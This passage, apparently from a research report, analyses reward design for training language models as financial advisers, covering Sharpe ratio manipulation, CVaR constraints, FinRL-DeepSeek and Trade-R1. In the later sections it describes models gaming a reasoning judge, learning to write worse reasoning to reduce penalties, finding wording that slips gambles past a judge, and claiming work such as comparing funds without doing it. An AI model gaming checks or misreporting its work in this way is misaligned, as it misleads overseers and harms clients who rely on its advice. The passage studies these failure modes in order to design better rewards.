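The best stake is where the derivative is zero:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = p − (1 − p)/b

For the earlier bet at 60 cents with a 70% chance of winning, b is 2/3 and the formula again gives 25%. But suppose the model is slightly overconfident and the true chance is 65%:

| Stake | Growth per bet if the chance is 70% | Growth per bet if the chance is 65% |
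|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | +1.6% | +0.5% |
| 25% | +2.2% | About zero |
| 50% | −0.7% | −5.4% |

A forecast error of 5 points eliminates all the growth from the full Kelly stake. Betting half that stake keeps about three-quarters of the growth if the forecast is right, and still makes money if it is off by 5 points. This is why many practitioners bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake.

The saver bets only when the model's forecast is well above the market price, which is when the model is most likely to have overestimated. So even a model that is calibrated across all events can be overconfident about the bets it recommends. Even when the forecast is exactly right, a smaller stake may suit her better. If her relative risk aversion is 3 instead of 1, her best stake on this bet is about 9%.

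### A reward with four terms

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combine several measures in one reward:

reward = w₁ × annualized return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio

The last two terms divide by beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1 tends to rise or fall by 1% when the market does. Suppose a portfolio has a beta of 1 and a downside deviation of 0.7% a day, and returns 10% in a year when the index returns 8% and cash returns 3%.

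| Term | What it measures | Value before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized return | Growth over a year | +0.100 |
| Downside deviation | Typical size of daily losses | −0.007 |
| Differential return | Average daily lead over the index, divided by beta | +0.0001 |
| Treynor ratio | Yearly return above cash, divided by beta | +0.070 |

With equal weights, the penalty for losses has little effect because the formula uses yearly returns but daily losses. If beta stays the same, one extra percentage point of yearly return would outweigh a doubling of the downside deviation. Srivastava and colleagues say users may rescale the terms but don't explain how they rescaled them.

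Dividing by beta causes a more serious problem when beta is negative. The paper assumes that beta stays well above zero, typically between 0.3 and 3, but its agent can bet on falling prices, which can make beta negative. Suppose a portfolio with a beta of −0.5 loses 7% in the same year. Its return is 10 percentage points below that of cash, so its Treynor ratio is −0.10 divided by −0.5, or +0.20. With equal weights and the same downside deviation, this portfolio scores about as well as the index that gained 8%.

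An adviser could, in principle, set the weights to reflect each client's preferences. Srivastava and colleagues instead tried a grid of weights that added up to 1, trained an agent with each combination and compared the results on historical data. Weights chosen this way fit the past market and may not suit the client. The researchers report that different weights made the agents more cautious or more aggressive, but they give no results for any particular weights.

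The reported results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. On Nvidia shares, the agent's profit peaked at 42%, compared with 38% for competing programs, and its largest drawdown was 8%, compared with up to 15%. On Broadcom, it earned 36.4% a year, which the paper compares with the long-run average of the S&P 500 but not with the return from holding Broadcom. These companies were already known successes, and the paper includes no test that removes one term of the reward to see whether it helped.

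*Towards Smarter Trading* (Li, 2026) more directly controls the risks a language model takes. The model must specify the size of each trade, a price at which to take profits and a stop-loss price at which to sell if the trade goes wrong. The main reward compares the account's value after five trading days with what it would have been if the model had done nothing. Another part of the reward favours purchases worth 5% to 15% of the account. That range limits the damage from one bad pick, but it is the same for every client, regardless of age or income.

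### Raising the ratio without skill

Selling options can raise a Sharpe ratio without any knowledge of where prices will go. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. The seller collects a fee and gives up any gain above that price. Goetzmann and colleagues considered an index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, when cash pays 5%. Holding the index alone gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. Also selling calls on 84% of the holding, with a fixed price 1% above the index's current price, raises the ratio to 0.73.

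The best strategy with two options also sells puts, which oblige the seller to buy at a fixed price even after the market falls. This raises the ratio to 0.74, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.75. The client gets steady fees in most years, but smaller gains in very good years and much larger losses in a crash.

According to Goetzmann and colleagues, selling puts seems to be partly how Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, came to claim the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. A model that recommends only shares could learn a milder version of this strategy, because shares in small companies behave somewhat as if their owner had sold puts on the market. The model could also favour rarely priced assets. Rácz explains that spreading reported losses over a longer period makes returns look steadier without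 changing their average.

Changing the amount of risk partway through a record also raises the Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the return a manager should aim for after a good or bad start. The examples below assume a standard deviation of 15% for returns so far and a future Sharpe ratio of 0.6.

| Average excess return so far | Excess return to aim for next | Volatility this requires |
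|---|---|---|
| 14% | 8% | 13% |
| 6% | 12% | 19% |
| 2% | 30% | 51% |
| Below zero | As high as possible | As high as possible |

The manager protects the ratio by taking less risk after a lucky start, but borrows to take more risk after a bad one. The client's needs are the same in every row, so at most one of these portfolios can be prudent advice to her. The differential Sharpe ratio creates a similar incentive, because its implied risk aversion falls after losses.

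Shortening the measurement period doesn't fix this. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* shows that paying managers for their Sharpe ratio over a short horizon harms an investor with a longer one. The loss is significant even when the investor's horizon is only slightly longer.

### A measure that resists manipulation

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Spiegel, derived a measure that an uninformed manager can't expect to improve with such tricks:

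score = ln(average of g^(1 − A)) ÷ [(1 − A) × Δt], where g = (1 + return) ÷ (1 + risk-free rate)

Δt is the length of each period in years, and A is again relative risk aversion. The score is the certain return above the risk-free rate that a client with this A would value as much as the portfolio. If A is 1, the formula divides by zero, so log wealth replaces it.

Suppose an option seller beats cash by 8% in nine years out of ten and loses 40% relative to cash in the other. The average is +3.2% a year, but with A at 3 the score is −2.4%, so the client would have been better off in cash. But if the record contains only the nine good years, the score is +7.7%. The measure prevents a manager from raising the expected score across all possible histories, but it can't penalize a strategy for a crash that hasn't happened yet.

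The measure is practical for training because each period adds its own term to the average. The reward for a decision therefore doesn't depend on earlier returns, and the model has no incentive to take more risk after a bad month. Maillard shows that when returns follow a bell curve, the penalty for risk is A/2 times the variance, which is the same as in the mean-variance reward. Negatively skewed returns increase the penalty, but often only slightly. For a portfolio with a monthly volatility of 6% and A at 3, he finds that one unit of negative skewness raises the penalty by about 3%, or less than 0.02 percentage points a month.

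The measure also needs an assumption about what an uninformed investor should hold. Its designers assume that the benchmark is the best choice for such an investor, and derive A from it:

A = [ln(1 + benchmark's expected return) − ln(1 + risk-free rate)] ÷ variance of the benchmark's log returns

If the benchmark's expected return is 7%, cash pays 2% and log returns have a standard deviation of 16%, A is about 1.9. A saver whose own A is 5 and who has no special information does best with about 37% of her money in the index and the rest in cash. With A at 1.9, the measure scores that portfolio at about 1.5% and the full index at 2.4%, so it would penalize prudent advice. Using her own A corrects this, but then a manager with no skill can beat the benchmark's score by holding more cash. That is a flaw when comparing fund managers, but holding more cash is appropriate advice for a cautious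 client.

### Whose risk the reward measures

Every reward in this section measures the risk of a portfolio, but two clients with the same portfolio can face very different risks. Suppose a client has $100,000 in an index fund and owes $80,000. If the fund falls by 10%, she loses half of her $20,000 net worth. If the fund's volatility is 16%, the volatility of her net worth is 80%. If the interest rate on her debt is 9%, repaying it also earns her a certain 9% return, which a reward based only on share prices leaves out.

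A job can raise or lower the right amount of risk. A tenured professor can wait out a crash because her salary continues. An employee of a carmaker who also owns car shares may lose her job in the same month that her savings fall. The risk to her is:

variance of savings + variance of earnings + 2 × covariance between them

The covariance measures how much the two move together. A reward computed from the portfolio includes only the first term, so the model gets no credit for steering her away from her own industry.

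The date when a client needs the money can change which investment is safer. Suppose she must pay $100,000 in ten years. At an interest rate of 4%, she can buy a government bond for about $67,600 that will pay that amount on that date. If rates rise to 5% next week, the bond's price falls by about 9%, and every reward described here would penalize the recommendation, but she will still receive her $100,000. If she instead puts the same money in a savings account and its rate drops to 2%, she will end up with only about $82,400, even though the account looks safer because its value never falls.

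A trainer could avoid these errors by including the client's debts, earnings and deadlines in each question, then scoring the utility of the client's whole financial position on the date she needs the money. Market records can supply the returns for this reward, but the trainer would need another source for realistic client circumstances and each client's risk tolerance.

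## Rewards that count rare large losses

Even a reward that includes a client's debts, earnings and deadlines can only penalize losses that appear in the record. Suppose a model advises the 60-year-old saver to buy a fund that gains 0.5% in most months but has a 1% chance each month of losing 60%. Its average monthly return is:

0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 60 ≈ −0.1%

On average she would lose money in this fund. But the chance of 36 months in a row without a crash is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%, so most three-year records of the fund show a steady gain of about 6% a year.

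Any reward computed from such a record will be high, because the record shows no losses or variation to penalize. Scoring the same advice for 1,000 clients doesn't help, because the fund would crash for all of them in the same month. If the fund does crash, a reward that caps the penalty for losses will leave out most of the damage.

### Copying a skilled manager's record

A fund can produce returns like these by selling insurance against a market crash. Foster and Young proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007) that a manager with no skill can use this method to imitate any record of steady excess returns.

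Suppose he runs a $100 million fund and wants to beat a safe investment by 10% this year. He sells options that pay their buyers $110 million in total if the stock market falls below a certain level. The options' price implies a 9.1% chance of that happening, so the buyers pay him $10 million and the fund now holds $110 million. If the market stays above the level, he keeps all of it and reports a 10% gain. If it falls below, the buyers take everything. In general:

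chance of matching a record ≥ 1 ÷ (compound excess growth in that record)

A lead of 10% a year compounds to a factor of 1.33 over three years, so he has at least a 75% chance of matching that record. Over ten years the chance is still 38.6%.

Hedge fund managers typically receive 20% of any profit above a benchmark. Foster and Young examined four ways to change this fee so that it would no longer attract managers without skill:

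| Proposed change | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Pay the bonus only when the fund reaches a new high | The fund reaches a new high every year until it crashes |
| Pay the bonus only at the end of ten years | The growth of the fund makes up for the chance of a crash |
| Make the manager invest his own money in the fund | The strategy doesn't reduce the average value of his stake |
| Fine the manager for poor returns | A fine that deters him also deters skilled managers |

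To see why fines fail, suppose the manager must deposit $10 million for a year and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager could earn an extra $1 million by investing the deposit herself, so she needs a fee of more than $1 million. The unskilled manager has a 9.1% chance of losing the deposit and otherwise collects the fee, so he also breaks even at a fee of $1 million.

In the paper's example of a bonus paid after ten years, a manager who starts with $100 million and avoids a crash collects $43.3 million. The paper calls this the expected bonus, but the figure leaves out the chance of a crash. Including that chance lowers the expected bonus to about $16.7 million, which is still a lot for a manager who adds no value.

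The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Taking back past bonuses doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

A trainer can penalize a model more heavily than an investor can penalize a manager, because a manager can turn down the job. But the result about track records still applies. If a trainer compares the three-year records of two checkpoints, one with real skill worth 10% a year and one that sells options, there is at least a 75% chance that the records look the same.

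### Value at risk and CVaR

A reward that counts rare losses needs a measure of the worst cases. Here are twenty invented monthly returns in percent, from worst to best:

−12, −7, −4, −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9

The worst 10% of the monthly returns are −12% and −7%. Value at risk is the smallest loss in this group, 7%, though some definitions use the next-worst return, which gives 4%. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the group, 9.5%. If the worst month had been −60% instead of −12%, value at risk would still be 7%, but CVaR would be 33.5%.

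Value at risk can miss the danger in the saver's fund even if the trainer knows the exact odds. The worst 5% of months consist of the 1% in which the fund crashes and another 4% in which it gains 0.5%. The return at the edge of that group is a gain, so value at risk shows no loss. CVaR is:

(1 × 60 − 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 11.6%

An index fund with an average monthly return of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 4.5% has a CVaR of about 8.7% if its returns follow a bell curve. CVaR correctly ranks the index fund as the safer choice.

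### CVaR as a penalty or a constraint

The simplest way to use CVaR in training is to subtract a multiple of it from the average return. The designer chooses the multiple, and training determines how much risk the model takes. Alternatively, the designer can set a limit, such as a CVaR of 8%, and train the model to earn the highest return within it.

Training programs usually turn such a limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

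score = average return − λ × (CVaR − limit)

new λ = old λ + step size × (CVaR − limit), but never below zero

With a limit of 8%, a step size of 0.05 and a starting λ of zero, training might go like this:

| Round | CVaR | Distance from the limit | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | +6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 11% | +3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 8% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 6% | −2 | 0.35 |

The model exceeds the limit in the first two rounds because λ takes time to rise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that starting λ too high instead slows learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing this method with a hard safety filter, which blocks forbidden actions.

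Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combined the method with PPO in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* and called the result CPPO. In each round, the agent completes a number of runs, and the program penalizes those whose returns fall below a learned threshold. If CVaR covers the worst 5% of runs and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the penalty is 2 extra points for each point below the threshold (0.1 ÷ 0.05).

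CPPO also resets the limit every round, based on the worst runs of the previous round, because a fixed limit makes less sense while the agent is improving. This would be a poor way to protect a client, because the limit becomes looser after a round with large losses even though the client can't afford to lose any more than before.

On five simulated robot tasks, CPPO earned more reward than plain PPO, for example 3,145 against 2,726 for a hopping robot. Avoiding the worst runs can also raise a robot's average reward, but investors usually have to give up some return to avoid large losses.

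### FinRL-DeepSeek

*FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025) applied CPPO to trading Nasdaq stocks and added information from news. For each stock and day, a language model read one randomly chosen article and scored the stock's prospects and its risk from 1 to 5. The prospects score changed the size of the agent's trades by up to 10%. The program averaged the risk scores across the portfolio and used the average to scale the run's return by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1 before applying the CVaR penalty.

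This multiplication works as intended only when the run loses money. With very risky news, a return of −20% becomes −22%, which increases the penalty. But a return of +20% becomes +22%, so risky news makes a profitable run look safer.

Benhenda trained the agents on 2013–2018 and tested them on 2019–2023. The CVaR figures are presumably for daily returns.

| Agent | Information ratio | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
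| PPO | 0.0100 | 3.94% |
| PPO with news | −0.0093 | 3.38% |
| CPPO | −0.0148 | 4.39% |
| CPPO with news | 0.0078 | 4.37% |

Both agents with a CVaR constraint had larger tail losses than plain PPO, but the differences may be mostly luck in training. When Benhenda reduced the effect of news on plain PPO's trades to at most 0.1%, the agent's information ratio still fell from 0.0100 to −0.0011, even though a change of one share in a thousand should hardly matter.

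In a second run, PPO seemed to do better in the rising market up to the end of 2021, and CPPO with news did better in the falling market that followed. The constraint therefore seems to have reduced returns while the market rose and helped when it fell, as a working constraint should. However, one turning point in one run is weak evidence.

The paper's formula also adds the CVaR penalty to a quantity that PPO maximizes, which would encourage large losses. Its example setting for the worst 5% would instead cover the worst 95%. These may only be errors in the write-up.

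Wang, Holzer and colleagues (2025), in *FinRL Contests*, report how one contest team's versions of the same four agents performed over the same test years:

| Investment | Value of $10,000 at the end | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | $30,451 | 36.6% |
| PPO with news | $19,443 | 34.1% |
| CPPO | $19,052 | 34.8% |
| CPPO with news | $19,126 | 43.0% |
| Nasdaq-100 index | $26,452 | 35.6% |

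Without news, the constraint cut profit by more than half but reduced the largest drawdown by less than 2 percentage points. Another team's agent had the highest return in the contest, 343%, but its portfolio had at one point fallen 92% from its peak, and few clients would have stayed invested through that loss.

The constraint may have had so little effect because of how the agents were trained. In a simulation based on past prices, every run can replay the same market history, so the runs differ only in the agent's random choices. The worst run then shows the agent's worst choices in that history, not how it would do in a worse market. Each of Benhenda's rounds of 20,000 trading days also fits only about 13 runs through the six training years, so the worst 5% is less than one run.

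### Too few losses to measure

A year of daily returns contains about twelve observations in the worst 5%. If returns follow a bell curve, a CVaR estimated from them has a standard error of about 8% of its value. Under a common heavy-tailed model, in which extreme returns happen more often, it is about 21%. The real error is probably larger, because a year's worst days often come from the same few weeks.

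The shortage is worse within a GRPO group. The worst 5% of eight rollouts is 0.4 of a rollout, and a trainer would need 200 rollouts per question to have ten in the worst 5%. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains that the usual method is inefficient because it updates the model using only the worst rollouts.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a second network to predict the threshold for a bad result on each question. The program can then compare a rollout with this threshold instead of ranking it against a few other rollouts. The designer can also vary what fraction of results counts as the worst cases, so one model can learn several levels of caution. But the network learns its thresholds from the same results, so the thresholds can't reflect a crash that is missing from those results.

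The saver's fund shows how badly a short record can mislead. The worst 5% of 36 months is 1.8 months, so the calculation counts the worst month fully and the next worst at 0.8:

| Crashes in 36 months | Chance | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | No loss (a gain of 0.5%) |
| One | 25% | 33% |
| Two or more | 5% | 60% |

The true figure is 11.6%, and no possible record gives an estimate close to it. A trainer would need about 25 years of monthly returns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

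### Adding losses that the data lack

A trainer can add the missing losses to the reward or forbid the positions that could cause them. Each method replaces some evidence with the designer's judgement:

| Method | What still comes from data | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of past crises | How far each investment fell | Which crises to include, and how often |
| Invented scenarios | The current prices of the client's investments | What happens, and how likely it is |
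| Heavy-tailed models | How often moderate losses occur | How quickly larger losses become rarer |
| Hard limits | Nothing | What to forbid, and for which clients |

Crisis replays are useful because the losses really happened. Wang and colleagues describe a test of cryptocurrency agents in May and June 2022, a period with two crashes. The best agent lost 35%, while a market index lost 51%. If such periods are used in training, their frequency strongly affects what the model learns. Suppose shares gain 1% in a normal month and lose 15% in a crisis month. If one month in 50 is a crisis, shares return 0.7% a month on average. If the trainer makes one training month in ten a crisis, shares lose 0.6% a month on average, and the model learns to advise even a 30-year-old to avoid them. Replays also miss dangers that weren't part of the original crisis, so a fund that insures against hurricanes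 could pass a replay of 2008.

A program can calculate how much the client's holdings would lose in an invented scenario, such as a 30% fall in the market in one month. If the program has access to the fund's positions, this can reveal the danger in the saver's fund before it has ever crashed. But the reward then depends on the probability of a crash, which the designer has to guess. If cash earns 0.2% a month, the fund is worse than cash when the chance of a crash is 1% a month and slightly better when it is 0.4%, and a three-year record is too short to show which probability is right.

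A heavy-tailed model estimates the chance of an extreme loss from how often moderate losses occur. One common version assumes that the chance of losing more than x is proportional to x to the power of −k. Suppose an investment loses more than 3% on one day in 100. The model predicts a loss of more than 12% about once in 25 years if k is 3, and about once in 100 years if k is 4. A trainer with ten years of data can hardly tell which value of k is right. The method also fails on the saver's fund, which has no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

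Hard limits don't require estimating any probabilities. For example, a program can reject advice to borrow money for investing or to put more than 5% of a portfolio into one company. Wang and colleagues used a 5% limit in one of their baselines, and their agents could not sell shares they didn't own. With a 5% limit, a client loses at most 5% of her portfolio if one company fails, however unlikely that failure seemed. But she could still hold shares in twenty banks that could all fail together.

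A ban on borrowing would not stop Foster and Young's manager, because he always has the full $110 million that he might owe. To stop him, a limit would have to cap the most that any position could lose and apply to every trade, since his options can expire within a single day. The manager in *Limits of compensation* (2013) makes one bet of this kind and then does nothing until the end of the year. A program that checked his holdings once a quarter could easily find only an ordinary index fund.

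Limits can also block prudent advice. A 5% cap on every holding would stop the saver from putting next year's living expenses into a single government bond, so the designer has to decide which investments are safe enough to exempt.

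## Judging conduct as well as result

A 5% cap or a ban on borrowing tests only what a model recommends. A trainer can also score how the model reached its recommendation, which is how US courts judge human advisers.

### How courts judge an investment

Most US states have adopted some form of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for trustees, who manage money on behalf of others. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Reviewing compliance* (1997), which enacts one section of the act, requires courts to judge a trustee's decision on the facts at the time "and not by hindsight". The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* goes further. It requires courts to judge the trustee's conduct instead of the return, and it does not count a return below a financial index as evidence of a breach. An excess-return reward, by contrast, penalizes every pick that trails the index.

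A fiduciary, someone who must by law act in another person's interest, can take risks and still be prudent in this sense. Stimmel Law, a California firm, explains that modern theories of risk and return replaced an older ban on speculation, and that the tradeoff between risk and return is now "the fiduciary's central consideration".

Courts apply a similar test to private pension plans under a federal law called ERISA. In the Fifth Circuit's *Laborers National Pension Fund v. Northern Trust Quantitative Advisors* (1999), a bank put $11 million of a pension fund's money into securities that pay out part of the interest on a pool of home loans and lose value when homeowners repay early. The bank sold them a year later for $4.2 million. The trial judge awarded the fund about $7.2 million in damages, but the appeals court reversed the award because ERISA's test is "one of conduct".

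The bank's bond manager had checked the fund's guidelines, read about the securities, simulated their performance and compared them with other bonds. The securities made up only 6.5% of the bonds he managed for the fund, and they tend to gain when rising interest rates hurt other mortgage securities. An outcome reward for this pick alone would have been about −62 points, before counting interest or subtracting a benchmark.

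The Third Circuit's *In re Quest Diagnostics ERISA Litigation* (2026) is a recent example. Employees of Quest, a laboratory company, sued because their retirement plan kept funds that had performed poorly. The judges began by observing that "even a good process produces disappointing results" (WilmerHale, *ERISA Requires a Fiduciary to Employ a Prudent Process*, 2026). According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026), the court first asks whether the process was prudent, and if it was, the plan's managers win. If it wasn't, the court asks whether a prudent investor would have made the same decision.

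The court assessed the process by considering whether Quest's committee had reviewed its adviser's data, understood the reasons for the advice and otherwise acted reasonably. The committee won because it had met every quarter, questioned the fund managers and put one fund on a watch list. But the judges warned that following an adviser blindly can itself be a breach. The same would presumably apply to a committee that blindly follows a language model.

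The role of poor returns as evidence is less settled. By late January 2026, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a case against Intel that involves the use of benchmarks for retirement funds, according to Law360's *Lawanda House Johnson, et al v. Quest Diagnostics Inc, et al*.

### When a lawyer's judgment fails

Lawyers have similar protection. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Legal malpractice; attorney error in judgment* (2017), judges tell jurors that a lawyer hasn't breached a duty just because a different recommendation would have turned out better. NWSidebar's *Court of Appeals Discusses Professional Judgment Rule for Legal Malpractice* (2022) describes a Washington state doctor who blamed an unfavourable hearing on his lawyers' choice of witnesses and exhibits. The courts dismissed his claim because the lawyers had exercised reasonable professional judgment.

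The protection covers only judgments that the lawyer knew enough to make. The Orange County Bar Association's *Are Lawyers Immune From Liability When Making Judgment Calls* (2019) discusses a lawyer who gave up a wife's claim to retirement benefits without researching the law. The court held him liable, remarking that there is "nothing strategic or tactical about ignorance". If a model didn't check the builder's contract before telling him to settle, its advice would fail this test even if the settlement turned out well.

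Courts seldom penalize careless advice that happens to make money, because the client has little reason to sue. But a trainer can score the conduct in every rollout, including those where careless advice turned out well.

### Grading without knowing the result

Whoever scores the conduct should not know the result. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated the quality of his thinking from −30 to 30, and they knew the odds:

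| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

He got $200 in both of the last two cases, but people thought less of his decision when the gamble would have paid off. GRPO has the same effect, because a rollout that recommends a safe investment gets a lower advantage when another rollout recommends a gamble that happens to win.

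Telling graders to ignore the result probably won't be enough. In the earlier experiment with medical decisions, four students said they had not considered outcomes, but all four rated successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points on a scale from −3 to 3. That is a tiny group, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, also found that outcomes influence how people judge decisions.

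### Trade-R1's combined reward

In *Trade-R1*, Sun and colleagues tried to build a check on reasoning into the training of a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model reads a day's market news, writes out its reasoning and picks shares. A program then finds the passages of news most relevant to those picks, and a second language model gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- whether the passages support the reasoning
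- whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- whether the passages support the decision

The average of the three is s. The judge doesn't receive the return, although it could remember how a well-known share performed.

The market part of the reward, r, is the portfolio's excess return over ten days, after trading costs. The program combines it with s as follows:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

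reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

A gain of 10 points therefore receives a reward of 15 if the reasoning is perfect and 5 if it scores zero. A loss of 10 points receives a penalty of 10 with perfect reasoning and 20 with the worst.

Multiplying r by s instead would let bad reasoning cancel a loss. A 10-point loss would reduce the reward by 10 if s were 1, but by nothing if s were 0. When Sun and colleagues tried multiplication, the average reasoning score was 0.711 for profitable picks and 0.578 for losing ones. With the two-part formula, the scores were 0.975 and 0.966.

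They conclude that the model had learned to write worse reasoning to reduce its losses. But the model has no access to the result while it is writing, so it would have had to learn which kinds of questions tended to lose money. Or perhaps its better-argued picks simply did better. In any case, the incentive is wrong, because better reasoning raises the reward only when the pick beats the index.

Rewriting the two-part formula as a single line shows why it avoids this problem:

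reward = 1.25 × r + (s − 0.75) × |r|

Here |r| is the size of the gain or loss. Raising s always raises the reward, and the effect is largest when the price moves a lot. Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler reward, r + 2s, in which better reasoning adds the same amount whatever the market does.

### What the combined reward achieved

All the trained versions learned from data on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, and the test covered July to October 2025. Each figure for a trained version is an average over five training runs.

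| | Reasoning score, China | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | | 17.9% | 3.31 | 10.4% | 2.42 |
| Untrained model | 0.897 | 32.6% | 2.79 | 16.9% | 2.18 |
| Returns only | 0.437 | 37.6% | 3.03 | 12.6% | 1.71 |
| r + 2s | 0.956 | 39.4% | 3.07 | 11.4% | 1.47 |
| Two-part formula | 0.974 | 37.8% | 3.04 | 15.3% | 1.95 |

Training on returns alone halved the reasoning score. Adding the reasoning check prevented this drop, with no apparent loss of returns on Chinese shares.

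The rise to 0.974 is less convincing because Sun and colleagues name only one judge model and appear to use its score for both training and testing. The model learned to score well with this judge, but a different judge or a human analyst might not rate its reasoning as improved. The fall to 0.437 doesn't have this weakness, because the returns-only model never trained on the score. On US shares, the two-part formula produced a reasoning score of 0.777, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.774.

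The evidence that the formula helps a model in a new market is also weak. On US shares, the model trained with the formula earned 2.7 points more than the one trained on returns alone, but its result typically varied by 4.3 points from one training run to the next. The untrained model did better than both. In each country, the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of the trained models. The tests covered four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods.

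The quality of the check seems to matter a great deal. When the judge read all the news at once instead of the selected passages, the trained model's return on Chinese shares was 26.5%, lower than the untrained model's 32.6%.

### A bonus for well-argued volatility

The formula has another problem, which appears when we apply it to a coin flip. Suppose a pick has an even chance of beating the index by 10 points or trailing it by 10:

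| Reasoning score s | Reward for +10 | Reward for −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −20 | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | +10 | −15 | −2.5 |
| 0.75 | +12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +15 | −10 | +2.5 |

The pick has no expected advantage over the index, but if its reasoning is perfect, its reward averages 2.5 points before GRPO rescales the rewards within the group. A pick that reliably beats the index by 1 point receives only 1.5. The formula rewards volatility whenever s is above 0.75, and the untrained model's average s was already 0.897.

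The bonus can easily outweigh skill. Suppose two shares both have an expected ten-day excess return of zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 points. If s is 1 and the returns follow a bell curve, the average reward for picking the more volatile share is about 0.6 points higher. Skill worth 2 points a year adds only about 0.1 points to a ten-day reward.

It is unclear whether this affected the trained model. Its largest drawdown on Chinese shares was 12.0%, compared with 10.9% after training on returns alone. But the model trained on r + 2s, which has no volatility bonus, also had a 12.0% drawdown.

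Multiplying gains by s instead of 0.5 + s would remove the bonus. Perfect reasoning would then leave gains and losses unchanged, and weaker reasoning would shrink gains and enlarge losses, so the coin flip could never earn more than zero on average. The reward would still be risk-neutral for well-argued picks, so it would also need a penalty for risk to suit the saver.

### Sound reasoning and prudent advice

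A high s means the evidence, reasoning and decision are consistent, but prudent advice also has to suit the client. A recommendation to put all of the saver's money into one drug company could be faithful to the news and follow logically from it, and none of the three scores would reflect her age or need for cash.

An example in *Trade-R1* shows how loose the reasoning can be. The task was to find distressed companies with new management that were reducing their debts. The model wrote repeatedly that the news contained nothing about new management and no debt figures, and it described one inference as "a bit of a stretch". It still recommended five companies, mostly because they had beaten analysts' forecasts, which it treated as a possible sign of restructuring. Sun and colleagues don't report which version of the model wrote this answer or what score the answer received.

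To check prudence, a trainer could start from the federal regulations that the Fifth Circuit cites in the pension case. They require a fiduciary to consider how diversified the portfolio is, whether it can supply cash when the plan needs it, and how its projected return compares with the plan's goals. For the saver, the judge could check whether the model found out when she will retire, what she owes and what else she owns. For the engineer with the settlement offer, it could check whether the model asked about trial costs and whether she could afford to lose.

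### Rewarding plausible writing

A model can pass such checks by learning to make its advice sound prudent. Suppose the reward is −10 for any answer that fails the check and the return for any answer that passes. Prudent advice always passes and averages +5, while an unsuitable gamble returns +8 on average. If the judge passes half the gambles, the average reward for a gamble is −1, so training discourages gambling. But if the model finds wording that gets more than 83% of gambles past the judge, they earn a higher average reward than prudent advice.

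Sun and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They stopped training after a fixed number of steps and leave open whether longer training would teach the model to get around the check.

Human advisers also have an incentive to write for the judge. Nixon Peabody advises retirement-plan committees to document the reasons for every decision. Hinshaw's *Alabama Civil Appeals Court Holds Error in Judgment Rule Requires Expert Testimony* describes a lawyer who lost an early victory in a malpractice case because he had given the court no sworn account of the reasoning behind his tactics. Kelly and Blanco (2026) report in *3rd Circuit Reinforces that ERISA Fiduciary Prudence Turns on Process* that the US Labor Department has proposed legal protection for retirement-plan managers who follow a defined process. A fixed list of steps is easier to follow, but it also makes it easier for managers to comply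 without thinking.

Still, a human adviser's file is better evidence than a model's explanation. Quest's committee had to hold its meetings before anyone could write the minutes, whereas a model can write "I compared six funds" without comparing any. A trainer can reduce this problem by using a program to check the record of what the model did. If the model writes that it read a company's accounts or simulated a market crash, the program can look for the document request or the calculation. This makes the claim harder to fake, though it won't show whether the model used what it found.

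### Using results to audit the checks

Results can help test whether a conduct check measures anything useful. A trainer could compare how past answers with high and low conduct scores turned out. If the high-scoring answers did no better, the judge may be rewarding style.

Such an audit can take thousands of cases. Suppose high-scoring share picks beat low-scoring ones by 2 points a year, and each pick's yearly return has 30 points of noise. The trainer would need about 3,500 independent picks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If well-argued legal predictions were right 65% of the time and poorly argued ones 55%, the trainer would need about 375 independent cases in each group.

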